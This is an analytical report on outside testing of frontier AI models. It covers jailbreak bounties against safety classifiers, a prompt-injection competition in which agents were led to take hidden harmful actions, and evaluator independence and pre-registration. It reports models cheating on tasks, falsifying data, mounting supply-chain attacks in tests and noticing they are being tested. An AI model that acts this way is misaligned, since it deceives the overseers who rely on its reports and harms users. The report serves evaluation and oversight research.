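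That accident was one of the incidents on which AISI based its test of Astra. OpenAI and AISI each tested for a kind of failure they had already suffered, and Astra passed OpenAI's test but failed AISI's. AISI's experience therefore explains its finding at least as well as its independence does, since OpenAI's staff could in principle have written the same scenarios.

OpenAI knew about the problem, because its system card reports an earlier AISI count of 60 attacks in 499 runs, or 12%, which fell to 2 in 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access. AISI made its simulations more realistic before the later count, which may account for some of the rise to 29.2%. OpenAI gave more weight to other evidence, including a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. Astra could well behave better than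 Sol in everyday coding and worse in a hacking exercise it can't solve. The overview's general statement about staying within scope doesn't distinguish between these two situations.

OpenAI released Astra with monitoring for misaligned behaviour. Six days later, it added to the card's limitations that seeing no failures in a test doesn't show that a model is reliable elsewhere. OpenAI didn't state in the card's change log whether AISI's results prompted the revision.

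### The Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has had outside attackers test successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which allows a comparison over time. These programs read a user's messages and a model's answers and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic was most worried about universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in a field. An amateur would need many such answers to build a weapon.

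*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. Anthropic counted 183 of them as active. They could earn up to $15,000 by getting answers to ten forbidden questions, and they spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, and nobody got more than six with roughly the same detail.

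One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak, but its author had benefited from a software error that let the model keep writing for up to 128 tokens, or word fragments, after the classifier flagged the answer. The outsiders had found a real flaw, though it was in the system around the classifiers.

The prototype also refused many harmless requests. Anthropic then developed more usable versions. One blocked over 95% of jailbreaks in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers, and raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

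In February 2025, Anthropic put a later version online and let anyone try to make it answer eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants sent more than 300,000 messages over an estimated 3,700 hours. Four people got through all eight levels, and Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak. The company announced this itself and paid the winners.

The public challenge produced a universal jailbreak and the bounty's invited attackers did not, but the two results are compatible with the same success rate. If each person's campaign counts as one trial, as Kaur recommends, the bounty's zero successes among 183 people give a 95% upper bound of 1.6% on the chance that a given attacker succeeds. In the public challenge, one of 339 people succeeded, or 0.3%. If that were the true rate, the bounty would still have found nothing 58% of the time.

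The public also attacked a different version, with different questions, so some of the change may have come from the system. The challenge does show that Anthropic could not have relied on the bounty's clean result for the later version.

Anthropic has kept testing since then. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a more efficient successor, thanks attackers recruited through HackerOne, as well as AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI. After about 1,700 hours of red teaming, Anthropic reported one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. A month later, AISI announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks that defeated the best-defended systems, including Anthropic's classifiers. AISI's specialists had automated their search and found a kind of attack that thousands of hours of mostly manual work had missed.

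### The injection competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a much larger public test. Gray Swan ran a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes, sponsored by AISI and several AI labs. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions that would make an AI agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, hide it from the user. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

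Participants had more access than most criminals would. They could see the conversation before their text went in, they knew which action they had to cause, and they could watch the model's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. The organisers hid the models' names so that people wouldn't all attack a famous one.

The percentages could still understate how often participants' attacks worked. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by all attempts, but participants submitted only about a quarter of their attempts for judging, so a successful attack that a participant didn't submit counts as a failure. Among submitted attempts, 12.8% succeeded.

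Attacks succeeded in many scenarios even when the success rate per attempt was low. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

For every model, successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts and showed no sign of levelling off. This doesn't show that participants kept finding new weaknesses, because someone who finds a method that works can reuse it with small changes, and the researchers removed only exact duplicates. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

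Four of the five families of attack that worked widely each came from a single participant. A large competition may therefore be useful mainly because it attracts a few exceptional attackers whom a lab wouldn't have known to hire.

An attack's success also depended on which model it had already beaten. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while those that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. A lab that tested a strong model with attacks collected from a weak one could easily find no successful attacks.

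No lab's own team attempted the same scenarios under the same rules, so the competition can't show that the labs had missed these attacks. They already knew that prompt injection sometimes worked. The competition did give them new attacks, because Gray Swan gave each participating lab the data on that lab's models. The competition now recurs, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026. OpenAI used attacks from two of the later rounds to test Astra.

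### Government specialists and a rival lab

Outside testers' different expertise mattered most clearly in a 2025 test of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites for its users. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to the product and then attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new security vulnerabilities that could let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on other websites.

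CAISI's testers at first thought the vulnerabilities were useless because of OpenAI's other protections. They then combined the vulnerabilities with an attack that hijacked the AI agent itself, and this worked about half the time. A team without expertise in both conventional security and AI models might have missed the combined attack. OpenAI had done its own testing, and says the collaboration led to stronger safeguards. This account comes from OpenAI, which wanted to publicise the partnership but had little reason to invent a flaw in its own product.

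In 2025, OpenAI also tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. These models were already on the market, so the results came too late to affect their release. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with requests about terrorist attacks and biological weapons with little resistance. OpenAI found that the Claude models were more vulnerable than its own to certain jailbreaks, and that they refused up to 70% of questions in a test for false statements.

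A rival has the skills of an in-house team and a commercial reason to find fault. Yet Anthropic rated OpenAI's o3 as better aligned than its own models, so simple hostility is unlikely to explain its other findings. Each company tested the other's models, so each also had a reason to be polite. Outsiders can also make mistakes about a model that its developer would not. Anthropic acknowledged that its test setup might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, especially on tasks with external tools.

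### When outsiders agree

OpenAI rated Astra's cybersecurity abilities as Critical, and outside tests have supported that. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found substantial improvement on easy, medium and hard security challenges, though Astra solved none in the top category, "Elite". In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted route for an attacker. Astra took control of the target in all 11 completed runs and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in all 12, while Sol failed every time. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report, says the two Astra models' behaviour supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both.

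The test was easier in some respects than a real break-in, because AISI switched off the models' safeguards and no human defenders were watching the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that a configuration error let the models reach protected systems more easily than AISI had intended. Still, the outside testers and the lab agree on the direction and rough size of the change. Their agreement is useful because a company can have mixed motives for calling its model dangerously capable. The claim brings extra restrictions, but it also advertises the product.

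Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 says external testing was consistent with its own finding on the acceleration of AI research. How much this adds to the evidence depends on the size of the outside test.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. That fits OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned. But Apollo had only three days, and at the highest reasoning setting Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in about half of the samples. Apollo warned that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way, and OpenAI included that warning in its card.

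### What drug trials suggest

Medicine has far more evidence on whether a test's results depend on who pays for it. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by sponsor. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer reported favourable results 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. If half of the other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about two-thirds of the sponsored ones would.

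The sponsored studies did not look worse on the usual checks for bias, and they did better on blinding, or keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. The difference must come from something those checks miss. A company can compare its drug with a weak alternative or leave a disappointing study unpublished. It may also choose to sponsor drugs that are more likely to work, which wouldn't be bias.

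The analogy between drug trials and AI red-teaming partly fails because a company running a late-stage trial hopes for success, while a lab's red team is supposed to find failures, and the lab benefits if it can fix them before release. A lab's incentives may therefore distort its choice of which results to publish more than they weaken its search for flaws.

Outside AI testers also have their own interests. Security companies sell protection against the flaws they find, and a dramatic failure gets more attention than a clean result. Medical reviewers can compare thousands of studies to see how much such interests matter. For AI there are only a few cases to compare, and labs helped arrange most of them.

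The review found that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in others, and that finding does apply well here. OpenAI disclosed AISI's unfavourable count in its card for Astra, but someone who read only the overview would come away with OpenAI's more favourable conclusion.

### Independence, numbers and expertise

In each of these cases, something besides independence could explain why the outsiders found what they did.

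| Outside test | Relation to the developer | What else differed from earlier testing |
|---|---|---|
| AISI on Astra | Government body with access from OpenAI | Scenarios drawn from other accidents |
| Public challenge to the classifiers | Anthropic ran it and paid the winners | Open entry, a later version, new questions |
| Injection competition | Labs helped to sponsor, design and write up the test | Hundreds of attackers, cash prizes |
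| CAISI on ChatGPT Agent | Government body with access from OpenAI | A team that combined two kinds of expertise |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Rivals testing each other | A different set of tests |

The cases best support expertise as the reason outside testers find problems that a lab's own team misses. CAISI's attack needed two kinds of knowledge, and AISI's scenarios drew on incidents that OpenAI's honeypot test did not cover.

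More testers can partly make up for less expertise, and the reverse. Suppose one person in 339 can find a universal jailbreak, as in the public challenge. A team of ten such people has a 3% chance of including someone who can, and a crowd of 1,000 has a 95% chance. If a lab can hire specialists who each have a 1 in 20 chance, ten of them are as likely to include someone who can as about 174 members of the public. The 1 in 339 figure comes from a single success, so the true rate could be very different. But the calculation shows why a small, skilled in-house team can miss something that a crowd finds.

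None of the cases isolates the effect of independence on finding flaws. Anthropic paid for both the bounty that found no universal jailbreak and the challenge that found one, so its sponsorship can't explain the difference. Labs also helped pay for the injection competition, which published a ranking and whose participants broke every model. Measuring the effect of independence would require giving equally skilled teams the same model, access and time, with the lab running some teams and an outside body running the others.

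Independence made a more visible difference to what the testers reported. AISI put Astra's supply-chain attacks in the title of its report, while OpenAI reported them deep in a long card whose overview calls Astra better aligned. Apollo could say that its own reassuring figures proved little. A lab's employees may reach the same judgement, but they don't usually decide what the lab announces.

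## What makes an outside evaluator independent?

An outside evaluator can be free to report what it finds and still depend on the developer for access to the model. AISI and Apollo reported frankly on GPT-6 Astra, but neither could have tested it before its release without OpenAI's permission.

A reader therefore learns less from the label "third-party" than from the terms on which the evaluator worked. Six questions cover most of those terms.

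| Question | Weak arrangement | Strong arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The developer, which can choose a different one next time | An outside body, or several teams selected independently |
| Who pays? | The developer, under a contract it may or may not renew | Someone other than the developer |
| Who sets the scope? | The developer supplies the questions and the pass mark | The evaluator chooses the methods and can widen the inquiry |
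| What access and time does the evaluator get? | A few days with the finished product | Versions without safeguards, internal records and at least 20 working days |
| Who controls publication? | The developer approves the text | The evaluator publishes, and the developer can remove only genuine secrets |
| Who must act on the findings? | Nobody | The developer answers each finding by a set date, and someone checks the fix |

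A developer could accept most of the strong arrangements by signing a different contract. Only the deepest kinds of access need technology that is still being developed.

### Choosing the evaluator and paying the bill

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can get a misleading result even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five teams each have an 80% chance of catching an unacceptable model. One team would wrongly pass it 20% of the time. If the developer hires all five and publishes only the most favourable report, that report would wrongly pass the model 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), assuming the teams' errors are unrelated.

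A reader could tell that a developer had shopped for a lenient evaluator only by knowing how many teams it had hired. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for regular outside audits of AI companies, reports that developers and evaluators generally negotiate each contract separately and in confidence. Some developers don't name their evaluators. The paper recommends standard terms, partly to stop this kind of shopping, and notes that OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for testing before release.

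Payment can influence an evaluator even when the fee doesn't depend on the result. SecureBio, an organisation that tests whether AI models could help someone make biological weapons, sometimes takes money from developers to cover its costs. It refuses funding that depends on what it finds, and it discloses in its public reports whether it took developer money. Those rules prevent a bonus for favourable findings, but they can't remove the concern, raised by Brundage and colleagues, that an auditor may expect to lose the next contract or access to the next model if it writes a critical report.

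The worry about access applies to unpaid evaluators too. METR says it took no payment for its investigation of the July 2026 Hugging Face breach. This removes one reason to go easy on OpenAI, but an evaluator still needs the company's goodwill if it hopes to examine the next model.

In other industries, rules on auditors' independence typically treat a client as a threat once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI auditors may struggle to stay below such limits because there are so few frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. An auditor that charges all its clients the same needs at least ten to keep each at 10%. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies with a published policy for managing catastrophic risks from such models. An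 auditor could meet the limit more easily by also taking on ordinary AI companies as clients.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the people who ran them and their funding sources. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations internally. There were few outside evaluators, the same ones recurred across developers, and developers funded some of them. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources supplied much of the money. The study relied on what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may have missed some financial ties.

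Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, because philanthropy is unpredictable and too small. If five companies contributed equally, the one under test would supply a fifth of the evaluator's fee instead of all of it. But all five would have an interest in gentle evaluations, so the evaluator's independence would depend heavily on who awards the grants. Under the plan, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, would convene the founding members and provide the first money. That would get the fund started quickly, but evaluators might worry about offending the whole industry instead of one company.

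Personal ties are harder to avoid because many people with the expertise to audit a frontier developer own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but would let other specialists take part if they disclosed their holdings. If a long waiting period for former employees would exclude too many experts, a recent one could work on a narrow technical question without leading the audit.

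### Setting the scope

A developer can also limit what an evaluator finds by deciding what it looks for. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes one example, AISI's test of the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.5. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked across a set of malicious requests. AISI devised the attack, but OpenAI supplied the requests. If the attack had failed, readers would have learned only about requests OpenAI chose.

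Brundage and colleagues think auditors should decide what to measure and what counts as success, and be able to widen the scope when they find something unexpected. They also want auditors to examine the company as a whole. A developer usually runs many versions of its models, some for particular customers and some for its own staff. An auditor could correctly find the public chatbot well protected but miss an internal version with fewer safeguards and more permissions. The public version can also change after the test if the developer relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool.

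A developer's advice can still improve a test, because the developer often knows best how to get strong performance from its model. OpenAI gives evaluators such advice and asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding tool. This is a sensible minimum, but an evaluator who tried only what the developer suggested would tend to repeat the developer's own test.

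The evaluator also needs control of the analysis. When METR tested GPT-5.4, its first results suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. It matters a good deal who decides which successes to discard, because that decision roughly halved the estimate.

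SecureBio controls its methods and analysis. It also keeps a set of tasks that it shares with nobody, and compares models' scores on those tasks with their scores on the rest. Developers receive only summary statistics, so they can't work out which tasks a model failed and train it to pass them.

### Access and time

An evaluator needs enough access to find a flaw if there is one. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it assigned to each word, and may let evaluators train the model further. White-box access lets them inspect and alter everything inside the model.

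Charnock and colleagues combine these with information and time to form three access levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safety training or safety filters | Outline of the training data and internal tests, with more detail on safeguards | At least 20 |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Also the deployment settings and a detailed account of how the developer ran its tests | At least 20 |
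| AL3 | White-box | Also full internal test reports, transcripts and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 |

Depth of access matters most when an evaluator finds nothing. A model might have a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how it behaves, and an evaluator could send prompts for months without finding it. White-box methods make such flaws easier to detect. Charnock and colleagues believe developers could offer AL2 today, but they know of no outside evaluator that has tried white-box testing on a closed commercial model.

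The 20-working-day figure comes from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Evaluators often get much less time, and those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Suppose a team has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw on each working day. Its chance of finding the flaw is then 14% in three days, 23% in five and 64% in twenty. The real gap is probably wider, because evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun ones that went wrong.

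Developers have reasons to prefer short tests, since long ones can delay a release and take up the time of staff who support the evaluators. A developer may keep changing its model during the 20 days of testing, so the evaluators test something different from what it releases. More time therefore helps only if the developer holds the model fixed or lets the evaluators check the final version.

### The security risks of deep access

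Deep access also creates dangers. An evaluator that tests safety filters learns how to get past them, and a leak of its notes would help attackers. An evaluator could also misuse a version of the model without safety training, for instance to plan a cyberattack. Even a model's word probabilities can reveal trade secrets, such as details of its size and design. An evaluator that works for several developers might also unintentionally carry one company's ideas to another.

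Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with precautions that other industries already use. Evaluators can work through an interface that keeps the model on the developer's servers. The developer can give them temporary accounts, limit their access to what their task requires, and log every file they open. For the most sensitive documents, evaluators can visit a reading room on the company's premises.

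Some of these precautions weaken the evaluator's independence. A company that logs every file an evaluator opens also learns what the evaluator suspects. A confidentiality agreement that protects a trade secret could also keep an embarrassing result from the public, unless the contract distinguishes between the two.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want a secure test environment that hides the company's secrets from outsiders and the evaluator's tests from the company. Anthropic and AISI have tried software from OpenMined for this purpose, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

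### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues set out four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. They also give their own rough estimates of the costs.

| Level | Length | What the audit could still miss | Demands on independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Any deliberate concealment, and abilities that are hard to draw out | Disclosure of conflicts of interest | $300,000 to $600,000 |
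| AAL-2 | Months | Sophisticated fraud and secret training runs | Waiting periods for staff who change sides, income from several clients, disclosed terms | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Collusion or tampering with the monitoring system | Payment from a source other than the company | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

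They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

An AAL-1 auditor of the invented lab would run some attacks of its own but would largely have to trust the lab's account of its 520 failed attacks. An AAL-2 auditor, one level up, would see samples of the test logs and repeat some of the tests, and could catch the lab if it had published only its favourable results.

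A sample leaves some doubt, though. Suppose the auditor reads 60 of the 520 transcripts, chosen at random, and agrees that all 60 attacks failed. The lab's judge could still have missed as many as 23 successful attacks among the others. If it had missed 24 or more, the auditor would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing none in the sample. Since 23 successes would be a rate of 4.4%, the auditor should probably read all 520 transcripts, which is still manageable.

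AAL-3 is the first level that requires auditors' pay to come from outside the company, and it also requires access that is very difficult to arrange today. But changing who pays requires no new technology, and a developer could combine outside payment with a short AAL-1 audit now. Brundage and colleagues wanted to see progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026.

### Publishing the findings

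If a developer can block publication, the published reports will make models look safer than they are. Suppose evaluators find a serious problem in 30% of their tests and developers block half of the reports that describe one. Readers will see a serious problem in only about 18% of published reports, even if every report is accurate.

SecureBio's terms show how an evaluator can protect secrets and keep control of what it reports. It sends developers a draft so they can identify confidential business information for removal, but they can't remove a result for being unfavourable. SecureBio also withholds details that could help someone cause harm, and says whether any cuts materially affect its conclusions. Where it can, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so the developer's summary isn't the only account of its findings.

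In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government department ISED recommends maximum transparency by default, with enough detail for other evaluators to repeat the work where feasible. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors and add context before publication. The auditor would record the company's objections so that readers could see how the auditor had dealt with them.

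Evaluators also rely on interviews with employees, which are of limited use if employees expect to suffer for speaking frankly. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers and, at AAL-4, rewards for those who report hidden computing or theft.

### How the proposals compare

SecureBio bases its practices on AEF-1, a standard it helped develop as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including adequate access, disclosure of conflicts of interest and control over methods. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes the practices of its member companies. According to the report, outside assessment can confirm a developer's claims, add an independent method or supply missing expertise.

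| Proposal | Main demand | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance levels (Brundage and colleagues) | Deeper access and stricter independence at each level | Paying the auditor, at the two lower levels |
| Access levels (Charnock and colleagues) | Access, information and time to suit the model's risk | Which level to offer for each release |
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | The evaluator controls its methods, analysis and report | Whether to fund the work |
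| OpenAI's playbook | Reports that state the claim, setup, budget and checks for errors | Who tests, who pays and who publishes |
| Frontier Model Forum's report | Outside assessment where appropriate | Which kinds of assessment to combine |

Guidance written by developers tends to be less demanding. The Frontier Model Forum says the right mix of assessments depends partly on a company's in-house expertise, so a confident company could decide that it needs little outside help. OpenAI's playbook is stricter about test quality, and a reader who had all the details it recommends could judge a result much better. But a company could follow all its advice and still choose the evaluator, pay it and decide what to publish.

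Outside evaluators have interests too. *Frontier AI Auditing* has authors from METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that test models and could benefit from greater demand for audits, though individual authors don't necessarily endorse every claim in the paper. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

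### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with continuing access to its operations. Later that month, executives of six technology companies signed a document at the White House that included a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). NPR describes a lopsided balance of power between companies and evaluators, who have no uniform rules to rely on.

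An embedded evaluator wouldn't be limited to three days, as Apollo was with Astra. It could follow a model through training, watch the developer make the release decision, and notice if the released version differed from the one it had tested. AAL-3 requires this kind of continuing access, but also white-box access and the authority to examine anything.

But the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* is a fair warning, because a promise of access answers only one of the six questions. If the company selects the evaluators, pays them and can end their stay whenever it likes, they may know more than any previous outsider but be less willing to say it. They would also work every day beside the people they judge, and familiarity is one of the biases that waiting periods and public registers of interests are meant to reduce. A fixed term that the company couldn't cut short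 and a right to publish would make the arrangement much stronger.

### Who has to act?

An evaluator can find and publish a serious flaw without any effect on the model. *Audit Cards* (2025) argues that audits work only if the tests behind them are rigorous and the results feed into decisions. Stelling and colleagues found little in companies' policies to guarantee this. They scored the twelve published policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. Most policies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. These scores measure written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice.

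*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 Belfer Center study by Casper, Singh and colleagues, looked for public evidence of what companies did. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings in them. They classified 211 as adverse, meaning that a test of an identifiable model or developer revealed something that might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety policies.

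The study's main result is that for 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. A response counted only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and if the company had publicly documented it and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

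This doesn't prove that companies ignored 86% of the findings. A company might fix a flaw quietly because describing the fix would help attackers. It might make one change in response to several reports and credit none of them, or decide that a safeguard it was already building would be enough. OpenAI revised the Astra system card without crediting an outside finding, and the study would not have counted a new safeguard added in the same way. Companies also had only a few months to respond to the latest findings before the study appeared.

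Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of findings that have no documented response. The study found documented responses to 25 of 179 findings, or about 14%. If companies document the fix and credit the finding in half the cases where a finding leads to a suitable fix, they acted on about 28% of the findings. If they do so in one in five cases, they acted on about 70%. The public record alone isn't enough to tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

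The 14% could also overstate safety, because a company can announce a fix that doesn't work. The Belfer Center study recommends formal mechanisms for response, repair, verification and follow-up, modelled on those in industries such as food, drugs and transport. Governments have done little so far. The study found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. If developers had to answer every significant finding in writing, even if only to explain why they had decided to do nothing, *d* would be close to 1 and a missing response would be much stronger evidence of inaction.

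## What would registering the evaluation in advance add?

Registering an evaluation in advance makes it harder for a lab to choose the rules after seeing the results. Pre-registration means recording the test plan and the decision rule, with a date that others can verify, before anyone knows the results. Without it, a lab can decide afterwards how to score the attacks, which categories to report, when to stop and what counts as a pass. There are usually several reasonable options for each of these choices, so a lab can pick the one that makes its model look better without publishing anything false.

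### Three answers from one test

When METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

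| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR's tasks can reliably measure |

Every row uses the same runs. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, so METR had a rule before it tested Sol, and it published the alternative figures too. An evaluator with no standing rule could have reported only the first figure or only the last, which is more than 20 times as long.

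METR's rule settled which figure came first, but it couldn't make the figure reliable. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far beyond other leading models partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and partly on the long-term trend. A registered plan could also have stated which time horizon would count as dangerous, and what METR would do if its tasks couldn't measure the horizon.

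OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. If an evaluator publishes a list of planned analyses before the test, readers can at least notice when one is missing from the approved report.

### What flexibility does to a clean result

Suppose attacks on the hypothetical lab's model have a true success rate of 1% in every category. If the lab names its four categories beforehand, there is only a 0.5% chance that all 520 attacks will fail.

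Now suppose the lab tests eight categories, with 130 attempts in each, and decides afterwards which four to report. There is a 14% chance that at least four of the eight will have no successes. For the same model, the lab can therefore accurately report "0 of 520" about 27 times as often as if it had chosen the four categories in advance.

A lab can also get a clean result by choosing when to stop. If it blames each successful attack on a fault in the test and starts again, it has about a 5% chance of completing a clean run of 520 within ten tries. Some of those faults may be real, but readers could judge that only if the lab had said in advance what counted as a fault and then reported every run.

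### Evidence from medicine and psychology

Medical researchers have used registration for much longer than AI researchers have. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease supported by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. All of the later trials had registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

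Registration could explain the drop because it forces researchers to name their main outcome in advance. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, they might have reported success in almost half of these trials, not far from the earlier rate.

But much else changed around 2000. The share of papers with a diagram accounting for every participant rose from 17% to 56%, and journals began asking authors to disclose their ties to industry. Regulators were also approving fewer new heart drugs, so there may have been fewer effective treatments to test. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some other explanations, such as a shift away from placebo comparisons. But they could not separate the effect of registration from that of the date, because no trial in the first period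 was registered and every trial in the second was. Several of the later trials had also begun in the early 1990s, so some may have been registered long after they started.

Psychologists have compared registered and unregistered studies from the same years. The difference is largest for registered reports, in which experts review the plan before the researchers collect data, and the journal usually agrees to publish whatever the result. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) reports Scheel and co-authors' finding that 44% of registered reports supported the first hypothesis they tested, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites another count, in which 60% of registered reports found no effect, five times the rate in ordinary papers.

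Besides being registered in advance, registered reports differ from ordinary papers in that reviewers can improve the design before the study is carried out. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared registered reports with standard papers on similar topics and rated the registered reports much higher for the rigour of their methods and analysis.

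To isolate the effect of registration, van den Akker and colleagues excluded registered reports and matched 193 ordinary preregistered studies with 193 similar unregistered studies. The preregistered studies had larger samples, and their researchers more often calculated beforehand how large a sample they needed, but the proportion of positive results was no lower. The preregistered studies had all won a prize or a badge and may be unusual, so this doesn't show that registration is useless. But it suggests that much of the gap Scheel and co-authors found came from outside review and the promise to publish. An AI lab that files a plan nobody reads should expect less benefit than one that lets outsiders criticise the plan and commits to publishing the result.

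These studies looked at experiments in which researchers usually hoped to find an effect, whereas a lab preparing a release hopes to find no successful attacks. If registration has the same effect on red teaming, labs that register their evaluations should less often report that no attack succeeded.

### Registered tests of AI models

Gringras (2026) writes in *Safety Under Scaffolding* that pre-registration is "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation", though this study was itself pre-registered. It examined whether models' scores on safety benchmarks change when developers wrap the models in scaffolds, software that might have a model criticise its own answer or split a task into pieces. Gringras tested six models on four benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 scored responses. The benchmarks covered bias, truthfulness, flattery and needless refusals.

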